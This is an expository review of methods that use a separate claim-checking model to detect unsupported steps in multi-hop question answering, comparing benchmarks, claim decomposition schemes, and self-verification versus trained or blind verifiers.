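# Using a separate claim-checking model to reduce hallucination in multi-hop question answering

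## Multi-hop questions and how unsupported steps arise

Question answering is the task of giving a short, correct answer to a question in ordinary language, often by drawing on a set of texts. A multi-hop question requires the reader to find a fact in one text and use it to look up the next fact in another. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually handle these questions by writing out intermediate steps before they answer. Some of those steps have no basis in the texts, a problem researchers call hallucination. It is especially harmful in multi-hop questions because later steps build on earlier ones. One remedy is to have a second model check the first model's claims against the texts.

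Kwon, Yoon and Hwang (2026), in *SAFE*, a paper on one such checking system, discuss a question that asks for the 1900 population of the second largest city in the home state of the performer of "Oh Yeah". The model receives ten passages along with the question, and four of them lead to the answer:

1. "Oh Yeah" → Charles Mingus. One passage describes *Oh Yeah* as a 1962 album by the jazz musician Charles Mingus.
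2. Charles Mingus → Arizona. Another gives his birthplace as Nogales, Arizona.
3. Arizona → Tucson. A third ranks Tucson second in the state, after Phoenix.
4. Tucson → 7,531. The last gives the number of people living in Tucson by 1900.

Each line is a hop, a link from a known fact to the next fact the question needs. Together, the four hops form the gold chain, the route from question to answer that the evidence supports. The other six passages are distractors, which the solver has to ignore.

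The solver is the model that reasons through the question and answers it. The text it writes before the answer is its reasoning chain. Each step of the chain makes one or more claims, which are single statements that a reader can judge separately. Even a short step can contain an implicit claim. For example, the passage in the second hop gives Mingus's birthplace, but the question asks where the performer is from, so the solver has to assume that he is from the place where he was born.

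In some multi-hop questions, one step depends on the answers to more than one earlier step. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) describes a multi-hop question as a directed graph in which each node is a single-hop question with arrows to the nodes that need its answer. One of its examples asks how many Germans live in the colonial holding that a certain country governed on Aruba's continent. A solver has to find the continent (South America) and the country (Portugal) separately before it can use both to identify Brazil and look up the figure.

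### The three benchmarks and their scores

Three collections of such questions recur in experiments on this task. For *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) paid crowd workers to write 112,779 questions, each about a pair of Wikipedia paragraphs. In most pairs, the opening paragraph of one article links to the other article, whose subject can act as a bridge. For example, to find out when the singer of Radiohead was born, a reader first has to identify Thom Yorke. Other pairs came from 42 lists of similar things and produced comparison questions, such as whether Iron Maiden and AC/DC come from the same country. The workers also marked the sentences that support each answer. In the usual setting, the solver sees the two gold paragraphs shuffled with eight distractors retrieved by a keyword search on the question.

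A program generated the questions in 2WikiMultihopQA from templates. Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, built the dataset from Wikipedia text and Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object. Of its 192,606 questions, the largest group (86,979) joins two triples end to end, as in asking who founded the company that distributed *La La Land*. A small group of inference questions leaves out the middle link, which has to be inferred from a rule. For example, a question about someone's grandfather doesn't mention the father. The rest compare two things, either directly or through a bridge, as in asking which of two films has the director who was born first. Bridge comparisons need four gold passages and the other types need two, and every question comes with ten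 passages in total. Each question also includes the evidence triples that make up its intended reasoning chain.

Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue because solvers could answer many questions in older datasets without following the chain. Their example from HotpotQA asks about a famous satirical novel by the writer of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. Only one person in the supplied passages is known for a satirical novel, so a solver can find the title without working out that the writer is Kurt Vonnegut. To prevent this, they took single-hop questions from five existing datasets and joined pairs in which the answer to one question was a named entity mentioned in the other. They then masked that entity in the second question and discarded the pair if trained models could still answer it. The filter seems to have worked. A model restricted to one passage reached an F1 score (explained below)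 of 64.8 on HotpotQA and 60.1 on 2WikiMultihopQA, but 32.0 on MuSiQue.

MuSiQue contains 24,814 questions of two to four hops, each with 20 passages. The distractors are harder because they come from passages that support other single-hop questions. *ConRAG* (2026) notes that each question also comes with its sub-questions, their answers and one supporting paragraph per hop. Just over half of the answerable development questions (1,252 of 2,417) have only two hops, so an average score on MuSiQue is a weaker measure of performance on long chains than the benchmark's reputation suggests.

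Researchers grade the final answers in three ways. Exact match requires the answer to be identical to the reference, apart from small formatting differences. F1 measures word overlap as the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the solver's words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that the solver produced). An answer of "7531 people" to the Mingus question has precision 1/2 and recall 1, so it scores 0.67 on F1 and zero on exact match. For judged accuracy, a language model decides whether the answer means the same as the reference. Some experiments make exact match less strict by accepting alternative forms of the answer, as *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) does with MuSiQue's official list of aliases.

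The choice of score matters a good deal. The last three columns below are averages from Kwon and colleagues for five open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 questions per benchmark, one step at a time, without any checking.

| Benchmark | Hops | Passages supplied | Exact match | F1 | Judged accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 2 | 10 (2 gold) | 51.1 | 68.3 | 85.5 |
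| 2WikiMultihopQA | 2 or 4 | 10 (2 or 4 gold) | 55.3 | 67.6 | 80.8 |
| MuSiQue | 2 to 4 | 20 (2 to 4 gold); 10 in this test | 40.2 | 52.8 | 63.9 |

Either about half or most of the same HotpotQA answers count as correct, depending on the column. Judged accuracy is probably closest to the truth. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) had people grade 1,288 answers from four datasets, including HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA. Exact match correlated with the human grades at 0.22 and F1 at 0.40. The three judge models correlated at 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85, so the reliability of judged accuracy depends on which model does the judging.

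An F1 of 100 is also the wrong yardstick, because people don't reach it. Crowd workers scored 84.5 on HotpotQA, 83.2 on 2WikiMultihopQA and 78.0 on MuSiQue when Trivedi and colleagues tested them on 125 questions from each benchmark. Current systems can also do better than the small models in the table. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, without a verifier, reached a judged accuracy of 82% on 100 MuSiQue questions in tests by Kwon and colleagues.

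### Unsupported claims and false claims

In this literature, "hallucination" first meant text with no grounding in a source document. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) recounts that the term later widened to cover fluent statements that are false about the world. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls these two meanings "faithfulness hallucination" and "factuality hallucination".

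*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri et al., 2026) defines two criteria for hallucination. Under the faithfulness criterion, an answer is hallucinated if it contains any claim for which the reference text does not provide sufficient evidence. Under the factual criterion, it is hallucinated only if the reference contradicts one of its claims, or if a specific claim such as a date or a name is untrue. A correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference is therefore hallucinated under the faithfulness criterion but not under the factual one.

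That disagreement is large enough to affect measurements. Valjakka and colleagues collected human labels for 900 answers under the factual criterion, then had language models label the same answers. For most pairings of judge and answering model, agreement with the human labels was higher when the judge was instructed to use the factual criterion rather than the faithfulness criterion. However, the researchers used a benchmark's short answer as the reference, and they accept that faithfulness is often the right target when a task supplies its own evidence.

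Multi-hop question answering over supplied passages is such a task, with the passages as *R*. An unsupported claim is one that the passages do not establish, whether or not it is true. If the passage about Mingus's birthplace were missing, a solver that supplied Arizona from its training would make a true but unsupported claim. If the passage about Tucson contained a misprint, a solver that copied the wrong figure would make a supported but false claim. A checker that works only from the passages should reject the first claim and accept the second. This is uncomfortable, but it fits the task, because someone who supplies documents generally wants to know what follows from them.

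A solver can therefore give a spurious correct answer, which is a right final answer reached through at least one unsupported or invalid step. Kwon and colleagues cite a question about the film for which Lauren Bacall's spouse won his only Oscar. The passages report Humphrey Bogart's Oscar for *The African Queen* and a radio series in which he and Bacall starred, but they never mention the marriage. A solver that answers correctly has supplied that fact from memory.

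*GRACE* (2026), a benchmark that labels individual reasoning steps, describes the same pattern and a milder one, in which the solver makes an unfaithful step, partly detects the problem and changes course, but leaves the error in the written chain. In its test set, 49.5% of the chains with an unfaithful step still ended in the correct answer. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025), which sorts reasoning chains by how they fail, has a category for the reverse case, in which every hop is correct but the solver still reaches the wrong conclusion.

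### How errors accumulate

Suppose a solver gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the other steps. It will then get all four steps of a four-step chain right about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Halving the error rate to 5% per step raises this to 81%, and reaching 90% would take about 97.4% accuracy on every step. *A Fano-Style Accuracy Upper Bound for LLM Single-Pass Reasoning in Multi-Hop QA* (2025) describes the same rapid drop in accuracy as the number of hops grows.

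Trivedi and colleagues use the general form of this calculation, in which a solver that performs all *k* steps with accuracy *p* per step succeeds with probability at most *p*ᵏ. Their results fit it fairly well. A system that split each question into sub-questions and answered them in order scored 57.9 F1 on two-hop questions, 47.9 on three-hop questions and 28.1 on four-hop questions. If we treat those scores as success rates, which is only roughly right because F1 gives partial credit, they imply per-step accuracies of 76%, 78% and 73%. A second model, which answered in a single step, scored around 42 regardless of the number of hops. A solver that skips to the last hop would show this pattern, because its chance of success does not shrink as the chain grows, but the paper does not establish that the model was doing this.

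Trivedi and colleagues assume independence for simplicity, but the assumption is only approximately true. The 66% figure would be exact if 90% were the chance of getting a step right *given that every earlier step was right*. An accuracy averaged over all steps differs because it includes steps that come after a mistake.

An error in an early hop carries over into the later ones. *THOR* (2026) gives the example of a question about which university the author of *The Hobbit* attended. The solver confuses the author with someone connected to the film, and the later hops are consistent with each other but concern the wrong person. Similarly, a solver that picked the wrong performer of a piece called "Oh Yeah" could read every later passage correctly and still report the population of the wrong city.

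*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) examined long runs of simple steps and found that models make more errors when their earlier errors are still in view, an effect it calls self-conditioning. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped considerably, but prompting the model to verify its own work did not fully solve the problem. According to a summary of this research in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), self-conditioning does not depend on model size and disappears when the model reasons at length before responding. The experiments used dictionary lookups and running sums, so it is unclear how strong the effect is over a chain of four hops.

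Steps also differ in difficulty. *LEAD* (2026), another study of long step-by-step tasks, found errors concentrated on a few hard steps. Three steps at 99% accuracy and one at 63% average about 90%, yet all four are correct only 61% of the time. But if most errors fall in the same few difficult questions, more of the remaining chains will be free of errors than the formula predicts. Some hops also don't depend on earlier ones, so *Omanic* (2026), a benchmark for step-wise evaluation, excludes them when it measures how errors spread. The 66% is a rough estimate, and the true figure for a given solver could be higher or lower.

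Early errors deserve the most attention because they can affect the most later steps. Kwon and colleagues report that 59% of the errors their system detected were in the first three steps, out of a maximum of ten. Some of this concentration is inevitable because far fewer chains have a tenth step than a first.

The verifier is the second model, which judges whether individual claims in the solver's reasoning are supported. Some papers call it a checker, including *MARCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). *MARCH* warns that unsupported intermediate claims can persist when training rewards only a correct outcome. With that kind of reward, a wrong final answer to the Mingus question receives the same score whether the solver misidentified the performer, the state or the city, or misread the population. A correct answer receives full marks even if the solver guessed one of the links, so the score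 doesn't show that any step was unsupported.

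## Breaking a reasoning chain into claims that can be checked

A verifier can identify which step went wrong only if the solver's reasoning is divided into pieces small enough to judge one at a time. For example, a solver might answer the Mingus question with "Mingus was from Arizona, whose second largest city, Tucson, had 7,531 people in 1900." That sentence makes three claims, and a single verdict on all of them would not show which one was wrong. Some systems have the solver write one checkable step at a time. Others let the solver answer freely, then use another model, called a decomposer, to split the answer into claims.

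### Three forms of claim

Kwon and colleagues take the first approach in their system, SAFE, where every step has to correspond to one triple of entity, relation and entity, such as (Charles Mingus, born in, Nogales). The solver still writes sentences, but its instructions allow only three kinds of step. An attribution step takes one fact from one passage and cites the passage. A logical step makes one comparison, calculation or inference from earlier steps. A final answer step contains only the answer.

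A triple gives the relation its own slot, so a verifier can accept that Mingus was "born in" a place and still require an inference to conclude that he was "from" there. But a triple has no slot for anything besides the subject, relation and object. The date in the last hop has to go into the relation, as "population in 1900", or it is lost. Converting text into triples is also unreliable. Kwon and colleagues had a language model turn the gold passages of benchmark questions into triples and then look for a path to the answer. The model found no valid path for some questions that the passages plainly answer, including one about which of two films has the older director.

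In *MARCH*, Li and colleagues use a decomposer to turn the finished answer into question-answer pairs, prioritizing numerical claims. A checker answers the questions from the passages without seeing the solver's answers, and the two sets of answers have to match. A question can include dates and conditions, but the checker doesn't verify the details in the question. If Tucson were the wrong city, the checker would still find 7,531 in the passages and the claim would pass. The answers can also fail to match when neither is wrong, for instance if the solver's answer is "Arizona" and the checker's is "Nogales".

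*Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) studies AI systems that search Wikipedia to answer multi-hop questions. Its system, EvidenceLoop, stores everything it retrieves under an evidence number. A solver that proposes an answer has to list its claims and cite the evidence number for each, as in "Kane has brother Chad [EID-042]". The verifier then fetches the stored text and checks that each source supports its claim, that the claims together lead to the answer, and that the answer addresses the question.

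Checking the claims together catches errors that checking each one separately would miss. For example, one chain answers a question about the father of Kane Cornes, an Australian footballer, by going from Kane to his brother Chad, from Chad to his stepmother Nicole, and from Nicole to her husband Graham. If Kane and Chad were half-brothers with different fathers, all three claims could be true and the conclusion would still be wrong.

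The evidence for EvidenceLoop's verifier is weak. When the researchers removed it, the score for turning sufficient evidence into correct answers fell from 25.0 to 23.5, and the score for finding evidence fell from 71.5 to 68.6. The test used 200 questions, so differences of that size could be due to chance. Removing the evidence store lowered the score for finding evidence more, to 63.0.

The table puts the last hop of the Mingus question into each form, with an invented evidence number.

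| Form | Last hop | What it captures | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple (Kwon and colleagues) | (Tucson, population in 1900, 7,531) | The exact relation between two things | Dates and conditions |
| Question and answer (Li and colleagues) | How many people lived in Tucson in 1900? 7,531 | A fact that a checker can find independently | Errors inside the question |
| Claim with evidence number (*Demystifying Deep Search*) | 7,531 people lived in Tucson by 1900 [EID-006] | The source behind the claim | Support that is spread over several sources |

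### Making each claim stand alone

A claim in any form has to make sense without the text around it. A verifier can't check "He was born there" because the sentence doesn't identify the person or the place. SAFE's instructions for extracting triples therefore forbid pronouns as subject or object and require the full name.

Qualifiers are easier to lose than names. The passage about Tucson calls it the largest city in southern Arizona and the second largest in the state. Without the word "southern", the first claim becomes false. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI systems that answer financial questions, requires a numerical claim to name the entity, the measure and the value, and to keep any unit, currency, period or date in the original. It also stores each claim with the shortest stretch of the answer that the claim came from, so a reader can compare the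 two.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) lists five requirements for splitting a sentence into claims. Each claim should stand alone, be something that evidence can confirm or refute, follow from the original sentence, and have a level of detail that suits the verifier. Together, the claims should cover every checkable fact in the sentence.

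The decomposer processes each sentence in four steps. First, it finds the part that can be checked. Second, it rewrites that part to make sense on its own, using the question and up to two sentences on either side. Third, it notes any relationships that splitting the sentence could destroy, such as cause, comparison or negation. Finally, it extracts the claims. If it cannot resolve a reference from the context, it must report that instead of guessing.

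Rewriting claims can introduce errors. If the decomposer replaces "he" with the wrong name, the verifier will check a claim that the solver never made. Replacing "he" with "the performer of 'Oh Yeah'" is also a mistake, because it adds the first hop to a claim about the second. Zhou and colleagues give their auditor a separate field for claims that don't match the original answer, so that it doesn't count extraction errors as the system's errors.

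### Hidden presuppositions

A claim can stand alone and still contain an unchecked assumption. *If We May De-Presuppose* (Roy Dipta and Ferraro, 2025) gives the example "A Bollywood movie won the Oscar in 1928". Checking this claim by asking which Bollywood movie won assumes that there was an Oscar that year, but the first ceremony took place in 1929. Similarly, the question "In which Arizona town was Charles Mingus born?" assumes the state, which the second hop is supposed to establish.

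In this method, a language model first splits the claim into questions, then rewrites each question to remove presuppositions. For example, it produces "Was there an Oscar in 1928?", followed by "If there was, has any Bollywood movie won that?" Finally, a reasoning model uses the questions and the evidence to reach a verdict on the original claim.

The evidence for asking questions is stronger than the evidence for removing presuppositions from them. The researchers measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported ones, under three prompts. On BioNLI, a set of biomedical claims, the reasoning model averaged 74.6% alone, 77.1% with ordinary questions and 77.5% with presupposition-free ones. On WiCE, a set of claims from Wikipedia, the averages were 76.8%, 79.8% and 79.2%, and removing presuppositions lowered the score under two of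 the three prompts.

The paper also presents the method as a way to reduce sensitivity to prompt wording, but ordinary questions reduced it more than presupposition-free ones. On WiCE, the gap between the best and worst prompt was 7.3 points for the reasoning model alone, 5.8 with presupposition-free questions and 3.5 with ordinary ones.

Roy Dipta and Ferraro did not check by hand whether the rewritten questions were free of presuppositions, so it's unclear whether the idea or its execution was at fault. The questions covered about 89% of the subclaims listed in WiCE, according to a language model judge. Answering the questions in a separate step before the verdict often reduced accuracy. This is a reason for caution about designs like *MARCH*, in which a checker's answers decide the outcome, although the two systems use those answers differently.

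In *DECOMPOSERL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) trained a model to ask better questions. They first had a language model judge rate each question's relevance, but it gave almost every question about 0.9, including misleading ones. They replaced this with a leave-one-out test. The judge reaches one verdict from all the answers, then another with one question and its answer removed. The question scores 1 if the verdict is right only with the question included, 0.5 if it is right either way, 0 if it is wrong either way, and −1 if it is right only with the question removed. The whole set receives its lowest score, so several good questions can't make up for a harmful one.

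A checklist tests whether each question is atomic, meaning that it covers a single point. The question must be a real question, have one focus, avoid joining subclaims with "and", have a verifiable answer, and refer to the specific entities in the claim. A second part of the reward multiplies the checklist score by scores for whether the evidence answers the question and whether the model's answer is faithful to that evidence, so a zero on any of the three makes the product zero. The trained 7-billion-parameter model reached a balanced accuracy of 86.3% on benchmarks similar to its training data and 69.8% on others. These figures measure the final verdicts, so they are only indirect evidence that the questions improved.

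### Claims that are too coarse or too fine

Verifiers learn from claims of a certain size and do worse on much larger or smaller ones. Magomere and colleagues compared decomposers in six test settings using macro-F1, which here averages the F1 scores for detecting supported and unsupported text.

| Decomposer | Claims per input | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DyDecomp, which decides only when to split | 1.7 | 65.9 |
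| Magomere and colleagues, trained | 8.1 | 71.8 |
| VeriScore, which extracts verifiable claims | 8.3 | 69.8 |
| FActScore, which extracts atomic facts | 22.9 | 65.5 |

The number of claims explains only part of the differences in this table. VeriScore and the trained decomposer produce almost the same number of claims but differ by two points, and DyDecomp also used a different verifier. The errors that occur with the fewest and the most claims are still informative.

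A checker misses errors more easily when claims are coarse. On a set of long chatbot responses, the pipeline with DyDecomp correctly identified 94% of supported responses but only 8% of unsupported ones, compared with 61% and 50% for the trained decomposer. A response with one false statement among many true ones looks mostly right, and a search based on the whole response is unlikely to find the evidence against that statement.

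Splitting a text into very small claims causes false alarms. In the tests on short texts, a text counted as supported only if all its claims were supported. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of good claims, independently of one another, it will reject a correct sentence about 10% of the time when the sentence is split into two claims and about 43% of the time when it is split into eleven. On one set of single sentences, the trained decomposer averaged about two claims per sentence and FActScore about eleven. Very fine splitting also produces claims that are not worth checking, such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date".

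Magomere and colleagues trained their decomposer to produce claims of the right size for a particular verifier. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate about 13,700 decompositions by a much larger model. They then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn a higher score, with equal weight on correct format, performance on a checklist of claim quality, and the verifier's accuracy on the resulting claims. The accuracy reward was 1 − (*p* − *y*)², which is highest when the claims lead the verifier to a confident, correct verdict. Here *p* is the geometric mean of the verifier's probabilities that the claims are supported, and *y* is 1 for a supported sentence and 0 otherwise.

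When trained on the verifier's accuracy without the checklist or the imitation stage, the decomposer learned to make fewer, coarser claims, about 1.5 per sentence on text like its training data. Its score on that text rose from 67.5 to 72.7, but its score on FELM, a set of world-knowledge answers, fell from 68.6 to 64.9. The full method scored 73.2 and 67.2, still slightly worse on FELM than the untrained model. Magomere and colleagues did not test the method on multi-hop claims, where a split is more likely to break a link between facts.

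### SAFE's error types and the order of testing

A verdict of "wrong" doesn't tell a solver what to fix. Kwon and colleagues divide errors into four categories, which contain ten types in all:

- Procedural errors are steps that don't advance the chain. One question asks whether the directors of two films come from the same country. After establishing that one is German and the other American, the solver repeats that the first is German. SAFE labels this step redundant. The other types are irrelevant steps, steps that do nothing, and steps taken after the answer is already available.
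- Attribution errors concern the use of the passages. A solver placed Lake Eden in New York because another passage described a place there called Eden, but the passage on the lake puts it in Alberta, Canada. This is a contradictory claim. The category also includes unsupported claims, claims that information is missing when it is present, and facts introduced too early.
- Logical errors are invalid inferences from earlier steps. If the solver concluded that the German and American directors came from the same country, it would be making one.
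- Final answer errors are answers that don't follow from the chain. One solver worked out which of two directors died first and then gave the director's name, although the question asked for the film.

The verifier checks each step in an order set by its instructions. For a final answer step, it first checks whether the answer matches the preceding steps. For any other step, it first looks for the procedural errors. If it finds none, it checks an attribution step against the passages or a logical step for validity. It stops at the first error and reports only that one.

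The verifier tests a step for relevance before testing it against the passages, so a step that is both irrelevant and false counts as a procedural error. This is one reason most of the errors SAFE detects are procedural, and it means the attribution count understates the number of unsupported claims.

SAFE can also reject a claim that the passages support. In the question about which director died first, the solver began with the date of Chester Withey's death. The date was correct, but the solver had not yet established that Withey directed either film. SAFE labeled the error premature attribution and returned feedback to identify the director first.

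### Separating unsupported claims from false ones

SAFE has one label for claims that the passages contradict and another for claims that they don't establish. A claim with either label may still be true. Zhou and colleagues' two-stage audit checks support and truth separately. They gave 230 real financial requests to 18 AI systems, each a combination of a model and the software that runs it, and extracted the claims from every response.

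In the first stage, an auditor model looks for support in the system's own record of retrieved text, tool outputs and calculations. The system's reasoning does not count as support. In the second stage, the auditor judges whether the claim is true, searching for outside evidence if the record isn't enough. The two verdicts combine into four outcomes:

| Outcome | Support in the record | Verdict on truth | Example |
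|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Yes | Any | Inflation averaged 3% from 1915 to 1970, as in the retrieved notes (the original book gives about 2.5%) |
| Verified but ungrounded | No | True | A correct definition of "cost of capital" that the system never looked up |
| Unverified | No | Undecided | A range of 5–5.5% for property yields |
| Hallucinated | No | False | A share price up 16.6% for the year, when the retrieved data imply a fall of about 17% |

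If every unsupported claim counted as a hallucination, between 43% and 91% of the flagged claims would be false alarms, depending on the system, because the auditor found them to be true. A system can have a high false alarm rate and still make very few false claims. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest rate, but the auditor refuted only 0.03% of all its claims. About 16% of its claims had no support in the record, and the auditor confirmed most of these. The lowest rate came from a version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash that left only about 3% of its claims unsupported.

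The auditor is fairly reliable. It agreed with financial experts on 92% of the sampled claims at each stage, about as often as the experts agreed with one another. However, the first stage needs a complete record. For one system with only a partial record, the audit found 99% of claims ungrounded, which may be due more to gaps in the record than to the system.

These percentages come from open-ended finance questions that the systems researched for themselves, so they are not estimates for HotpotQA or MuSiQue. In those benchmarks, claims are judged against the supplied passages, so flagging a true but unsupported claim would not be a false alarm. A researcher who wants to count false claims still needs something like the audit's second stage.

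## Deciding who checks and what the checker sees

A verifier can be separate from the solver in its weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model responds), its context (the text it receives before it responds), or its training, such as practice at finding errors. A system can have one of these differences without the others, so two papers that describe a separate verifier may mean different things.

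In *MARCH*, Li and colleagues use a single set of weights for the solver, the decomposer and the checker, but keep the solver's answer out of the checker's context. In SAFE, Kwon and colleagues use a second model as the verifier, train it on examples of faulty steps, and show it everything the solver has written so far. The verifier in *CaVe-VLM-CoT* (Rao, Raza and Ramachandram, 2026), a system for questions about images and text, also sees everything, but it is a different, larger model with no special training for the job. In the older *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) used the same model to draft and check, and changed only the context by having it answer questions about its draft without seeing the draft.

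| Design | Weights | What the verifier sees | Trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-verification, as Kwon and colleagues tested it | Same as solver | Question, passages, solver's steps | No |
| Chain-of-Verification (Dhuliawala and colleagues) | Same as solver | Questions about the draft | No |
| MARCH (Li and colleagues) | Same as solver | Questions about the answer, passages | Yes, together with the solver |
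| SAFE (Kwon and colleagues) | Different | Question, passages, solver's steps | Yes, on labeled errors |
| CaVe-VLM-CoT (Rao and colleagues) | Different | Retrieved evidence, images, solver's steps | No |

### The case against self-verification

Self-verification is the simplest arrangement because it needs no second model. Doubts about it go back to *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023). According to Kwon and colleagues, that paper found that models often fail to correct their own reasoning without an outside signal about the right answer. Chang and Geng (2026) add in *RAudit*, a paper on auditing models' reasoning, that such attempts often reinforce the model's initial bias.

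In 2024, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues separated finding an error from fixing it and reported the result in their title, *LLMs Cannot Find Reasoning Errors, but Can Correct Them Given the Error Location*. If that holds for multi-hop questions, locating the bad step is the harder task, and a verifier that does only that can leave the correction to the solver.

Kwon and colleagues tested self-verification on 3,000 questions from the three multi-hop benchmarks. The solver checked each step after writing it and revised the step if it found an error. The table gives the average accuracy without and with self-checking, according to two judge models.

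| Solver | gpt-oss-120b as judge | Llama-3.3-70B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8 → 74.9 | 74.0 → 72.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.7 → 75.1 | 77.0 → 73.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 → 74.3 | 63.8 → 56.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 80.6 → 77.5 | 76.4 → 74.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.0 → 74.1 | 75.0 → 72.2 |
| Average | 76.7 → 75.2 | 73.2 → 69.6 |

Self-checking lowered nine of these ten scores. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B's score under the first judge, which rose 7.7 points, while its score under the second fell 7.6. The two judges graded the same answers and differed by less than three points on the unchecked ones, so the 18-point gap on the self-checked ones is odd. In a separate test on 300 questions, self-checking lowered Llama's accuracy from 66.3% to 56.7%. Llama's self-checked scores under the first judge may be a reporting mistake, because they are within two points of Gemma's on every benchmark.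 The other four solvers lost 3.9 points on average under that judge, which is probably a better estimate of the harm than the overall drop of 1.5.

The result also depends on which score is used. With self-checking, average exact match rose from 48.9 to 52.4, even though judged accuracy fell. Self-checking may have made the answers tidier without making more of them correct, but this is a guess.

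The evidence for stronger models is thin. On 300 questions, self-checking lowered accuracy from 85.0% to 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and from 86.7% to 84.3% for GPT-5.4 mini. Each drop is about seven questions, and GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy rose seven points on 2WikiMultihopQA but fell on the other two benchmarks.

The Mingus question shows how a self-check can mislead a solver. In the fourth step, the solver swapped Tucson and Phoenix, naming Phoenix as Arizona's second largest city. The self-check flagged the step as off-topic because it gave no population, but accepted the claim about Phoenix and advised the solver to find the city's 1900 population, which the passages don't contain.

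By the ninth step, the solver was correctly describing Phoenix as the largest city, which should have ended the search for its population. The self-check was right to flag this step but gave the wrong reason. It objected only that the step was redundant, and it recommended external sources. In the tenth step, the last one allowed, the solver followed this advice, attributed a figure of 10,611 to the Census Bureau, and gave it as the answer. The correct figure, 7,531, was in the passages the solver already had.

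Giving the verifier different weights may matter less than training it. SAFE's verifier is Qwen3-8B with extra training, and Qwen3-8B itself is one of the five solvers. With that solver, judged accuracy was 77.5% when the model checked its own steps and 86.3% when the trained verifier checked them. Both checkers started from the same model, so the training probably accounts for most of the difference.

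A different model can also be a poor judge. Rao and colleagues report that an 8-billion-parameter verifier made the right decision to accept or reject only 9.9% of the time. This is well below chance, which suggests a strong bias toward one verdict. A 32-billion-parameter verifier was right 52.5% of the time on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, which is still close to chance. Even so, adding the citation and verification stages raised answer accuracy by 16.7 points with the larger verifier, compared with 4.3 points with the smaller one. This may be because every rejection triggers a new search for evidence, which can help even when the rejection was unjustified.

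### Blind checking

In blind checking, the verifier judges a claim without seeing what the solver wrote. The idea comes from Chain-of-Verification. In one example from Dhuliawala and colleagues, a model listed politicians born in New York and included Hillary Clinton. It then wrote a question about each name, answered that Clinton was born in Chicago, and produced a new list without her.

This can work because models answer narrow questions more accurately than they write lists. When the researchers asked Llama 65B for people of a given profession born in a given city, only about 17% of the names were correct. When they asked about each name individually, the model answered about 70% of the questions correctly.

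The paper compared two versions of the method. In the sighted version, the model wrote and answered its questions with the draft in its prompt. In the blind version, it answered each question in a fresh prompt that left out the draft.

| Task | Score | No check | Sighted | Blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists from Wikidata (56 questions) | Precision | 17 | 29 | 32 |
| Lists from Wikipedia categories (55 questions) | Precision | 12 | 15 | 22 |
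| Questions with several answers (418 questions) | F1 | 39 | 46 | 48 |
| Biographies | Facts supported, % | 55.9 | 60.8 | 63.7 |

The blind version did better on all four tasks with the same weights, so changing the context alone can help. But the advantage is small, and on every task except the Wikipedia lists, most of the improvement came from asking the questions rather than from the blinding. Checking also shortened the lists. On the Wikidata task, the blind version cut wrong names per list from 2.95 to 0.79, but it also cut correct names from 0.59 to 0.38.

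The wording of a question can reveal the claim to a blind checker. "Was Hillary Clinton born in New York?" contains the claim, while "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" does not. On the Wikipedia lists, blind checking reached a precision of 19 with yes/no questions and 22 with open ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues also give examples in which ChatGPT tends to agree with the claim in a yes/no question, whether or not it is true.

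Some part of the system still has to compare the blind answers with the draft. In the biography task, using a separate prompt for each comparison raised the share of supported facts from 63.7% to 71.4%, a larger gain than the 2.9 points from blinding. The best version therefore answered the questions without access to the draft, then used the draft when comparing the answers.

In MARCH, Li and colleagues apply blind checking to questions with supplied passages. They argue that a verifier that sees the question, the passages and the answer together suffers from confirmation bias and tends to check whether the answer is coherent instead of whether the passages support it. The Chain-of-Verification results fit this argument. MARCH's experiments vary the training reward, the base model and whether the checker learns along with the solver, but none compares the blind checker with one that sees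 the answer. The direct evidence for blinding therefore comes from Chain-of-Verification, which tested a 2023 model answering from memory on tasks that were not multi-hop.

*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that Chain-of-Verification may confirm incorrect responses when it works from memory, without external data. Supplying passages reduces that risk, but a blind checker with the solver's weights could still misread a passage the same way the solver did. MARCH's checker answers each question several times during training and takes the majority answer, which removes random errors but not consistent ones.

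### When a claim depends on earlier steps

Hiding the original model's answers from the checker is harder in a multi-hop chain, because the question for a later hop has to refer to the result of an earlier one. If the question names Tucson, the checker doesn't test whether Tucson is the right city. If the question instead refers to the second largest city in the home state of the performer of "Oh Yeah", the checker has to solve the whole problem again, and a mismatch no longer shows which hop went wrong.

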